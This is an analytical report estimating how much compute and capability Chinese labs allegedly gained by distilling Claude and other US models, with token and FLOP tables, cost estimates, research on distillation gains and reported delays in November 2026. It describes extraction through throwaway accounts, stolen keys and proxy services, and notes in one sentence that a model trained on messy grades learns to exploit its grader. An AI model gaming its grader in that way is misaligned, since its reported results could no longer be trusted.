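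FLOP counts also understate how long the chips are busy. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using 5,000 chip-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data. That yielded about 4.3 billion tokens, or about 860,000 per chip-hour. Even at 4 FLOP per active parameter per token, the chips did only about a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as the same chips did in pre-training.

Part of the gap comes from wrong answers that DeepSeek threw away, and providers' counts already include that kind of waste. The rest comes from chips running less efficiently when they generate text. If inefficiency explained the whole gap and every other assumption were at its high end, generating the text that Moonshot and MiniMax took would have used more than 3 million chip-hours, slightly more than V3's pre-training. I don't think this is likely, but the estimate can't exclude it.

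### DeepSeek's small count and September's large one

In February Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Generating them would have taken between 0.01% and 0.11% of the FLOP used to pre-train V3.

CNAS compares the tokens extracted in the February campaigns with R1's fine-tuning set, using Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the set. It writes that even divided among the three accused companies, the extracted tokens would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude". If the total was 150 to 400 billion tokens, an equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large as the set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But the exchanges were not split equally, and DeepSeek's share of the tokens comes to between a quarter and three-fifths of 6.4 billion. Epoch AI's estimate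 assumed 8,000 tokens per example. DeepSeek later reported a set of 4.3 billion tokens, and its share is between a third and nine-tenths of that.

Lambert guessed that a small team was behind this traffic, unknown to most of DeepSeek, and expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. Going by the February count, I think he was right about the effect. R1 shows that a few billion tokens can be enough to teach a strong base model to reason, but only if they are mostly worked solutions, and DeepSeek used some of its prompts to get grades or politically safe replies.

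The September counts are much larger, and the table applies the same assumptions to each. It uses V3 only as a unit of size, since none of this text could have been used to train the original V3.

| Traffic, as Anthropic attributes it | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each | Generation FLOP, teacher of 100–500 billion active parameters | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | $3 \times 10^{20}$ – $4 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.01–0.1% |
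| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $7 \times 10^{21}$ – $9 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.2–2.6% |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $3 \times 10^{22}$ – $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.8–10% |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | $8 \times 10^{20}$ – $1 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.02–0.3% |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $7 \times 10^{21}$ – $9 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.2–2.6% |
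| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | $2 \times 10^{22}$ – $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.7–9% |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | $5 \times 10^{22}$ – $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.4–18% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ – $4 \times 10^{24}$ | 9–115% |

The five September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 1.9 to 4.75 trillion tokens. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the total. Generating that much text would take between 12% and 145% of the FLOP used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February count, so Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek is no longer very informative.

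If Alibaba really took 1.5 trillion tokens or more, it had far more than it needed for supervised fine-tuning. Even ten times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, an increase Lambert called "very reasonable", would be only 200 billion tokens. Alibaba could have used some of the text for pre-training or thrown most of it away. The exchanges could also be much shorter than 10,000 new tokens, which I suspect is a large part of the explanation.

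Even these volumes are small beside a whole pre-training set. If a teacher in my range wrote all 14.8 trillion tokens that V3 trained on, its chips would need between 0.9 and 4.5 times V3's pre-training FLOP. Some companies use a teacher on that scale internally. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained some Llama 4 models by "codistillation", in which a smaller model learns from a much larger one while both are training, and sees as much data as the larger one. An outsider would struggle to do this through an API.

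### What the text would have cost to buy

A list price is a poor guide to the FLOP used to generate a token, because prices vary far more than compute does. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, although Epoch AI judged the two models to be roughly equal in performance. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap to OpenAI's large markups.

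List prices help estimate how much spending DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out. Buying as much text as R1's whole fine-tuning set, 4.3 billion tokens, from o1 at list price would have cost about $260,000, or 5% of V3's stated cost. Doubling that stated cost would have required 93 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many. No public account gives the amount of text DeepSeek took in 2024, so the missing purchase cost could be anywhere from nothing to millions of dollars. But the $5.6 million would badly understate spending only if the campaign was very large.

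I assume a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude in 2026, about what Anthropic charged for its Opus models early in the year. At that price, the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took would have cost $3.75 million to $10 million. Each $10 change in the assumed price moves the total by $1.5 million to $4 million. MiniMax's part would have cost between $3 million and $8 million, which is 2% to 6% of the $141 million it spent on research compute in the year to September 2025. The periods don't match, but the comparison suggests that MiniMax could have afforded the text.

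The September total comes to between $47 million and $119 million at the same price. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the daily bill would have been at least $750,000. Alibaba could pay that, but it would be strange to spend so much through throwaway accounts and virtual cards. The operators probably paid much less than list price, and the exchanges probably contained much less new text than Lambert's range implies. The US agencies describe developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and Anthropic says that proxy services use stolen cards and stolen API keys. Where a key was stolen, another customer may have paid for the text.

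The provider's own cost is lower still. At V3's pre-training efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, the $3 \times 10^{22}$ to $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in the February estimate would cost between $50,000 and $650,000, or perhaps ten times that if the chips generate text as slowly as DeepSeek's figures suggest. So the February campaigns could reasonably be valued at a few hundred thousand dollars of chip time, several million dollars at list price, or some smaller sum that the operators actually paid.

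### Sources of error

The most likely way to overstate how much text the teacher wrote is to count repeated context as new. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so software that uses one for a long task typically resends the whole conversation each time. In a hypothetical programming session of 30 exchanges, each exchange adds 500 tokens of instructions or test results and a 500-token reply from the model. By the last exchange the model processes 30,000 tokens, and the average per exchange is 15,500, which is within Lambert's range. Anyone who took that average as the model's output, rather than the 500 tokens it wrote each time, would overstate the teacher's writing by a factor of 31.

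Lambert's wording suggests he means the response alone, but his range looks long for a single step in a programming task. If his numbers describe the whole exchange, the text worth training on in the February campaigns could be nearer 10 billion tokens than 400 billion. The error in FLOP would be smaller, because reading a token takes the model about as much arithmetic as writing one, unless the provider has stored its intermediate results from the previous request and can skip the repeated part.

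Hidden reasoning can make the compute behind an exchange larger than its visible text implies, because the provider's chips have to generate that reasoning even when the customer never sees it.

Undetected traffic could raise every estimate. CNAS argues that the published figures cover only the campaigns that companies detected and disclosed, and that the real volume is probably far larger. One reason is that customers can reach Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little or nothing of that traffic. A laboratory can also spread its requests over several American models, so that each provider sees only a fragment. If Anthropic caught a tenth of what Moonshot and MiniMax took, the estimate of 1% to 12% would become roughly 10% to 120%. I have no basis for choosing a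 tenth over a half, and as far as I can tell, nobody else has published one.

Some exchanges with the teacher never became training text. Zhipu's cleaning is one example, and Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments and to research model designs. In February Anthropic described distillers using Claude to invent reinforcement-learning tasks that the student then attempts. These exchanges count toward outsourced generation compute, because Anthropic's chips did work the laboratory wanted done, but not toward the tokens the student imitated.

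The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed on for their own customers are harder to include in this estimate. Claude answered questions that Kimi or DeepSeek's models would otherwise have had to answer, so the laboratories saved the compute needed to serve those customers, whether or not they trained on the replies. That is a real gain for a company short of chips, but it does not explain how its models became good.

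Pooling several laboratories causes a simpler mistake. Nobody trained a model on all 190 million exchanges, and the February total mostly describes MiniMax.

Finally, a laboratory can buy text that a teacher wrote for someone else, as SenseTime allegedly did. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this is hard to stop because the original users may be legitimate. The formula also fails here, because the provider's chips had already generated the text for another customer. The purchase adds nothing to the provider's load and leaves no exchange with the buyer in its records, yet the buyer can train on the text just as well. Five laboratories could buy the same conversation and all learn from text that was generated once. For purchased logs, the only useful figure is the number of tokens in the student's training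 data.

### When the teacher had a teacher

A student can learn from a model that was itself distilled. DeepSeek has a chain of this kind among its own models. It built an R1-series model on V3-Base, then used that model to teach V3 to reason. A rule that adds the teacher's training compute to the student's would count V3-Base's $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP twice in V3's total, once directly and once through the teacher, because V3-Base is V3 before post-training.

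Chains also run between companies and countries. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, the American company whose distillation experiments supplied some of the figures for teacher and student compute, released Inkling, a model with public weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built Inkling from scratch but used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. "From scratch" means that the company didn't start from another model's weights, so a model built from scratch can still have learned from another model's text.

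The data from Kimi K2.5 came early in post-training, the last phase of Inkling's training. Tom's Hardware relays a South China Morning Post claim that Kimi K2.5 and other models generated "early training data" for Inkling, which seems to conflict with Axios's account of the timing. Raschka, who publishes technical notes on new models, gives enough detail to reconcile the two. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight teachers, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts by the model.

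The company's formal disclosure is much vaguer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* has one sentence on synthetic data, which confirms that the company "generates and uses synthetic data" but names no teacher. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models on his blog, found "almost nothing of interest" in the document. The evidence for the teacher's identity therefore comes from Axios and Raschka. I believe them because they agree on the stage and the model. Neither reports any breach of Moonshot's terms.

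Willison quotes the company's figure of 41 billion active parameters for Inkling, and Thinking Machines Lab gives 45 trillion pre-training tokens, so the rule of 6 yields about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is more than three times V3's compute, so V3 is becoming an outdated comparison. It is also slightly above the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, though the margin is well within the rule's error. September's 190 million exchanges come to between 3% and 43% of the compute for a run of Inkling's size.

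Kimi probably contributed very little compute to Inkling. Thinking Machines hasn't said how many tokens it used. Suppose it was 20 billion, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and that Kimi K2.5 has as many active parameters as V3. Generating the text would then have taken $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about 0.01% of Inkling's pre-training. Because Kimi's weights are public, Thinking Machines could have generated the text on chips it rented itself, in which case the compute counts as its own and not as borrowed from Moonshot.

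Anthropic says that Moonshot generated over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, but does not say which Kimi model it trained on them. If Moonshot used them to train K2.5, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come originally from Claude, and one American company would have gained from another's work through a company in Beijing. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed such gains, others can freely distil them from its model. Inkling shows that any developer can do the same with an open model.

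I would count toward each student only the compute its own teacher used to write text for it. K2.5's total would then include Claude's generation for Moonshot, between $7 \times 10^{21}$ and $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint pre-training on text and images with about 15 trillion tokens, so using V3's active parameter count, Claude's generation would equal between 0.2% and 2.6% of K2.5's pre-training compute. That generation happened once, and everyone who downloads K2.5 benefits from it. I would count none of it toward Inkling, just as I wouldn't count o1's training toward R1.

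This counts the FLOP correctly but doesn't trace the capability, which can pass from model to model with very little compute. Exchange counts can't trace it beyond the first transfer either. Anthropic's logs would show Moonshot's requests to Claude, but neither company would have a log of Inkling's developers running a downloaded copy of Kimi on their own machines.

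## Estimating how much capability the borrowed outputs added

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much work a provider's chips did for a rival. It doesn't measure how much the rival's model improved, which determines how much compute the rival avoided using.

The direct way to measure the gain would be to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and compare the two. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because it requires the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled text, parts of which are held by several American providers. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have instead distilled small models from teachers with public weights, where they know exactly what went into the training.

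### What small students gained

Early results were discouraging. Thinking Machines cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the warning that a student model may copy its teacher's style but not its accuracy. Such a student can impress people who read a few of its answers and still do badly on a test with an answer key.

Teacher models then began to produce better training data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to models such as Gemini, QwQ and R1, which let users see their long reasoning. A student model trained on reasoning has to predict every intermediate step, so it can learn the teacher's methods as well as its style.

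DeepSeek released several such student models along with R1. It made them by fine-tuning existing open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples from R1, without reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on AIME (a US mathematics competition for strong school students), MATH (a set of mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

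| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME. The smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, so the estimated gain depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI says these models were distilled in the strict sense, with access to R1's output probabilities, but Hugging Face and Guha et al. describe plain fine-tuning on R1's text. If the students were trained only on text, they are a fair guide to what a customer of a closed API could do, because such a customer gets little besides text.

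Epoch AI's figures don't include the students' scores before training, but Guha and colleagues compare scores before and after. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a student model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science, using Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B as the teacher.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 69.0% |
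| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| HMMT (university-run mathematics contest), February 2025 | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Average of all 12 tests | 24.0% | 55.3% |

These are very large gains for fine-tuning alone. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so the student's score rose from about what guessing would produce to more than half right. The researchers did not use four of the tests, including AIME 2025 and HMMT, during development, so they are less likely to have tuned the recipe to those questions. Training did not improve the student's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions. Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require recalling a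 lot of knowledge.

Scores from different testers are hard to compare. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model scores 49.1% on GPQA in Epoch AI's table but 33.2% in tests by Guha and colleagues. This 16-point gap, which comes from the testing set-up alone, is as large as many of the gains that people attribute to distillation.

### Why the same number of answers can teach different amounts

The OpenThoughts project released four generations of training data, and student models improved as the data grew. A student trained on 17,000 examples scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than the untuned Qwen model. The score rose to 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with a million, and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved between generations, so size accounts for only part of the rise.

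The choice of questions can matter as much as their number. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of coding questions. They took 31,600 questions from each source, had R1 answer them, and trained a separate student on each set. The best student averaged 38.8% on eight tests in mathematics, code and science, and the worst averaged 21.6%. The untuned model averages about 31% on the same tests, so training on R1's answers to badly chosen questions made the student worse. Two developers could therefore take the same number of answers from the same teacher, as counted in the provider's logs, and get very different results.

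The strongest model is not always the best teacher. R1 beats QwQ-32B on several tests, by 23% on one of them. But when both answered the same coding questions, the student trained on QwQ's answers averaged 44.2% and the one trained on R1's averaged 42.3%. For mathematics questions, the averages were 44.2% and 41.6%. The student of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 0.5% on three coding tests, compared with about 17% for the untuned model.

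In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert likewise reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 both struggled to switch to the most capable teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". Thinking Machines planned to use Qwen3-32B to teach an 8-billion-parameter student, but found that Qwen3-8B worked slightly better.

These students were all small, and most came from Alibaba, as did the teachers that suited them best. A larger student might get more from a stronger teacher. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a developer gains most by distilling the best American model available.

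Guha and colleagues also tested something close to using a teacher to clean data. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of coding questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics, they had a small OpenAI model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. The best filters beat random selection by 6% for code and 4% for mathematics. Discarding the teacher's wrong answers brought no significant improvement. Since small models did the useful filtering, a developer that uses Claude only to clean data may save very little compute.

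### Turning scores into avoided compute

One can estimate the compute that distillation avoided by working out how much an undistilled model would need to reach the same score. Epoch AI did this for the models distilled from R1. Distillation seemed to save several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the result because the two estimates differ so much.

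Epoch AI looked for cases where a model does well across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on six times fewer tokens. Its recipe included other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats six times as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But savings in tokens and parameters don't translate directly into savings in FLOP. Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that distillation can save a developer several times its compute over a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. CNAS accurately cites the essay for the claim that distillation meaningfully improved scores on specific benchmarks, but Epoch AI calls its evidence for the broader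 range of skills "shoddy".

If distillation makes a developer's compute $g$ times as effective, and the developer spends $C$ on its own training run, then

$$\text{avoided compute} = (g - 1) \times C$$

For a run the size of V3's pre-training, $C$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If $g$ were 3, the developer would have avoided $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is 17 to 220 times the compute Anthropic's chips likely used on the February campaigns of Moonshot and MiniMax. A modest number of tokens could therefore save a developer far more compute than was used to generate them.

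However, the choice of $g$ depends on an assumption about what the developer would have done otherwise. The R1 students learned to reason, and a reasoning model beats an ordinary model with the same pre-training whether it learned from a teacher or by trial and error. If DeepSeek's account is true, it turned V3-Base into R1 without a rival's reasoning, using 147,000 chip-hours, or about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A developer that already had an equally good base model and knew the recipe could have saved at most that much compute by copying o1's reasoning, not counting the experiments it took to find the recipe. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40. The higher one applies if the developer would otherwise have done a bigger pre-training run, and the lower one if it would have done its own reinforcement learning.

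### What Apple's scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's quality from the resources that went into it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly Apple researchers, fitted one for distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on a few billion to 512 billion tokens.

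Their measure of quality is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the words that actually came next in a text. Lower is better. For ordinary training, a standard form of the law is

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the data. More parameters or more tokens shrink the bracket, with diminishing returns, towards a floor $E$ that no model can beat.

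Busbridge and colleagues predict a distilled student's cross-entropy from its size, the number of tokens it learns from and the teacher's cross-entropy. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through how well the teacher predicts text, so two teachers that predict equally well should produce equally good students, even if one took ten times as much compute to train. This is another reason to leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total.

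A better teacher usually produces a better student, up to a point that depends on the student. Beyond that point, a stronger teacher makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in what the two models can learn, which is only partly a matter of size. The OpenThoughts result with QwQ and R1 looks similar, but it came from fine-tuning on text, and differences in the two teachers' writing could explain it equally well.

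To decide when distillation beats ordinary training, the researchers count compute in a way that matches the distinctions in this dispute. If $F(N)$ is the FLOP that a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, training on a token costs about $3F(N)$, and the total is

$$C = 3F(N_S)D_S + \delta_{1}F(N_T)D_S + \delta_{2}\,3F(N_T)D_T$$

with $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher. The first term is the student's own training. The second is the cost of running the teacher, roughly the outsourced generation compute, and the third is the teacher's training compute. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the developer has to pay for that item and 0 if it doesn't.

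When the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That threshold rises with the size of the student. When the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training gives the better result at every compute budget tested. A developer that distils a rival's model is in the first situation because the rival has already trained the teacher, and if access is cheap, the developer also pays little to generate the outputs. Distilling would therefore probably appeal to a company short of chips.

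The law is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The students used to fit it were far smaller than Kimi K3 and learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, whereas the accusations mostly concern text that developers would use in post-training. Cross-entropy is also a poor measure of skill at long programming tasks. However, some students outperformed their teachers, so a model that scores above its alleged teacher may still have learned from it.

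### What reinforcement learning leaves to the student

In reinforcement learning the student has to make its own attempts, on chips that its developer owns or rents. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores every token the student writes, gets more out of each attempt. For a token $x$ the reward is

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x) - \log p_{\text{student}}(x)$$

In the sentence about pouring coffee from the start of the report, the student gives "thermos" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.02, so the student's reward for writing it is −1.6. The student also gives "cup" a probability of 0.10, but the teacher gives it 0.35, so the reward for writing it is +1.3. On-policy distillation therefore shows which words the student got wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives only one number for a whole attempt.

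Thinking Machines used open models to estimate how much compute on-policy distillation saves. Its 8-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. It extrapolated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts and $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP of student training. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts and $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, including the teacher's compute. Fine-tuning would therefore take about 9 times as much compute, or about 30 times as much if its total includes the teacher's compute for writing the 2 million answers. In Alibaba's Qwen experiments, on-policy distillation used a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and raised the GPQA score from 55.6% to 63.3%, compared with 61.3% for reinforcement learning.

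A rival's closed API doesn't allow on-policy distillation, because it won't return the teacher's probabilities for the student's words. Microsoft researchers reported a partial workaround in 2025. They trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and used its score as the reward. This removes the need for probabilities, but the student still has to generate its own attempts. Laboratories therefore mostly use their own models as teachers. According to Hugging Face, Z.AI ends GLM-5's training by distilling from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, to recover skills that later training had eroded.

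Grading is the part of reinforcement learning that a closed model can do. Lambert doubts that it helps much, because a model's grades are messy and a developer couldn't afford to grade with a model like Fable. But a well-funded laboratory could pay for it. Thinking Machines' Inkling made more than 30 million attempts during reinforcement learning. A 2,000-token grade for each would total 60 billion tokens, or about $1.5 million at $25 per million tokens, before the cost of reading the attempts. The laboratory might also have only some of the attempts graded. Messy grades are a harder problem, because a model trained on them learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

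### What a head start is worth

Example answers from a teacher are especially useful at the start of reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Without them, the developer can have its own model try many times and keep the rare successes.

Suppose a developer wants one correct solution to each of 10,000 hard problems. Its model has 37 billion active parameters, like V3, and each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, which takes $7.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries, the solutions require $7.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 0.02% of V3's pre-training compute. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, they require about 2% of the compute and perhaps 20% of the chip time, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. If it never succeeds, no amount of compute will produce the solutions.

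So the teacher's answers help a developer a great deal if its model solves none of the problems, but only a little if it already solves some. Lambert similarly thinks distillation is most useful when a model moves into a new domain. His example is the physics benchmark CritPt, where American laboratories are far ahead. The developer could collect prompts in that domain, get a frontier model's solutions, and fine-tune on them before starting reinforcement learning.

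### The dispute over how much it matters

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and saying that it gives them "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower spending on frontier models. According to the Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies also say that distillation can reduce the need for compute, electricity and foundational research. None of these accounts quantifies the savings. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Moonshot allegedly used American models to improve its supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That goes beyond the head start that Lambert describes, though "reinforcement learning" could mean using the American models to grade or write practice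 tasks.

The White House was more dismissive of distilled models in April. According to its memo, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), they "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. The memo's view that distilled models are inferior imitations and the agencies' view that a rival is closing the gap can both be partly true, since different skills transfer to different degrees. But officials who hold both views need to explain which skills they mean.

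CNAS infers from the companies' behaviour that distillation benefits them greatly. These are capable firms in a very competitive market, and they have put a lot of effort into distillation, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't working. CNAS also argues that the gains compound, because a model improved in post-training can help produce data for the next pre-training run.

Companies' spending on distillation supports a weaker conclusion than CNAS draws from it. A rational company distils if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost, and the cost is often low. At list price, MiniMax's alleged February traffic would have cost 2% to 6% of its yearly research compute spending, and the operators probably paid less. A purchase of that size makes sense even if it improves the model only modestly. Alibaba's traffic in the summer of 2026 supports CNAS's conclusion better because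 it was much larger, if Anthropic's counts are right.

CNAS also cites Chinese researchers. Wang Xiang of Fudan University wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Both statements are useful evidence that companies distil, but weaker evidence of how much capability this adds, because neither man compared a model with and without the borrowed data.

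American laboratories buy expert-written examples from companies such as Scale AI, and China has no comparable industry, so CNAS suggests that developers there may depend on distillation instead. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (separate from Lambert's Interconnects), agrees about the shortage but argues that someone in China would meet the demand if distillation stopped, because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories. On this view, the setback would be temporary, and worst for independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which can't draw on a large parent's data. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba fit this theory badly, because Alibaba has plenty of its own data, yet Anthropic attributes more exchanges to it than to all the other companies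 together.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that people overstate how much distillation helps. He says the large gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and distilled examples mostly help it get started. He points to R1-Zero, which learned to reason without distilled examples, and says that a developer cut off from American models could use some extra compute to train repeatedly on the best of its own model's answers. He adds that Chinese experts could write examples by hand, as American experts do for American laboratories. Zyphra itself distils from other models because this is much cheaper than paying people, so Millidge has practical knowledge of the technique and a reason to defend it.

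Millidge's case doesn't account for the other uses of a teacher model. He writes that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice environments that a model can't cheat and checkers that score it reliably. According to Anthropic, the accused companies used Claude for some of this work. It allegedly helped Alibaba build environments, invented tasks for distillers and graded answers against DeepSeek's rubrics. If those charges are accurate, American models may have helped with this bottleneck as well as with the head start.

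Lambert's view is closer to Millidge's than to the agencies'. He says that fine-tuning sets for reasoning have contained roughly a million prompts, that the prompts are now often harder to get than the answers, and that fine-tuning is the start of a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning before a model gets near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He expects distillation to keep losing importance as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance and as open models become good enough to serve as teachers. Lambert and CNAS agree that fine-tuning prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but they disagree about how much of the later improvement to credit to fine-tuning. Settling that would require comparing training runs with and without the teacher's data.

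### The delays of November 2026

The closest thing to such an experiment came when American companies got better at blocking distillation. On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that this had slowed two Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has the English text. Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques* has Reuters' machine translation into French, with details about Moonshot.

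Two unnamed people said Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. A third person said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which found it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and began extracting it from Google's and Meta's instead.

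Under a separate measure that took effect on 19 November, the US Commerce Department requires licences for data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies access to advanced computing above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The reports attribute different delays to the two measures.

| Delay | Cause, according to the source | Status on 26 November |
|---|---|---|
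| GLM-5.5 misses its November release | Partly the safeguards against distillation | Had happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | The chip rule | Forecast |
| Moonshot's development slows | The safeguards against distillation | Reported, with no missed date |
| Moonshot's major releases come 12 months apart or more, up from six | Complete loss of overseas computing | Forecast, if access ends |

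The chip rule is unlikely to have caused the first delay. It took effect only in the month Z.AI had planned to release the model, and operators already providing the service have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA. Companies may have reacted early, though. Boursorama, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot declined to comment.

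That leaves one anonymous source linking the safeguards to GLM-5.5's delay, and that source said they were "partly" responsible. A model four times the size of its predecessor can be late for many reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation should mainly affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing should hurt the big pre-training runs behind flagship models. By his reasoning, a distillation block should delay a model like GLM-5.5 least. Z.AI also published an intermediate release, GLM-5.4, that same week, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and claimed that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. The report includes no independent test of that claim.

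The evidence on Moonshot is harder to interpret. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that six-month pace, its next major model was due around January 2027, so it wasn't overdue in late November. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and not from distillation. OpenAI has since linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning.

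If the source is right that Moonshot turned to Google and Meta, the company valued the data enough to find other suppliers, and the safeguards never cut it off from teacher models. The slowdown would then measure the effect of switching from Claude and GPT to Moonshot's next choices, and would be weak evidence of how the company would do without any American teacher.

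## Testing a finished model for traces of its teacher

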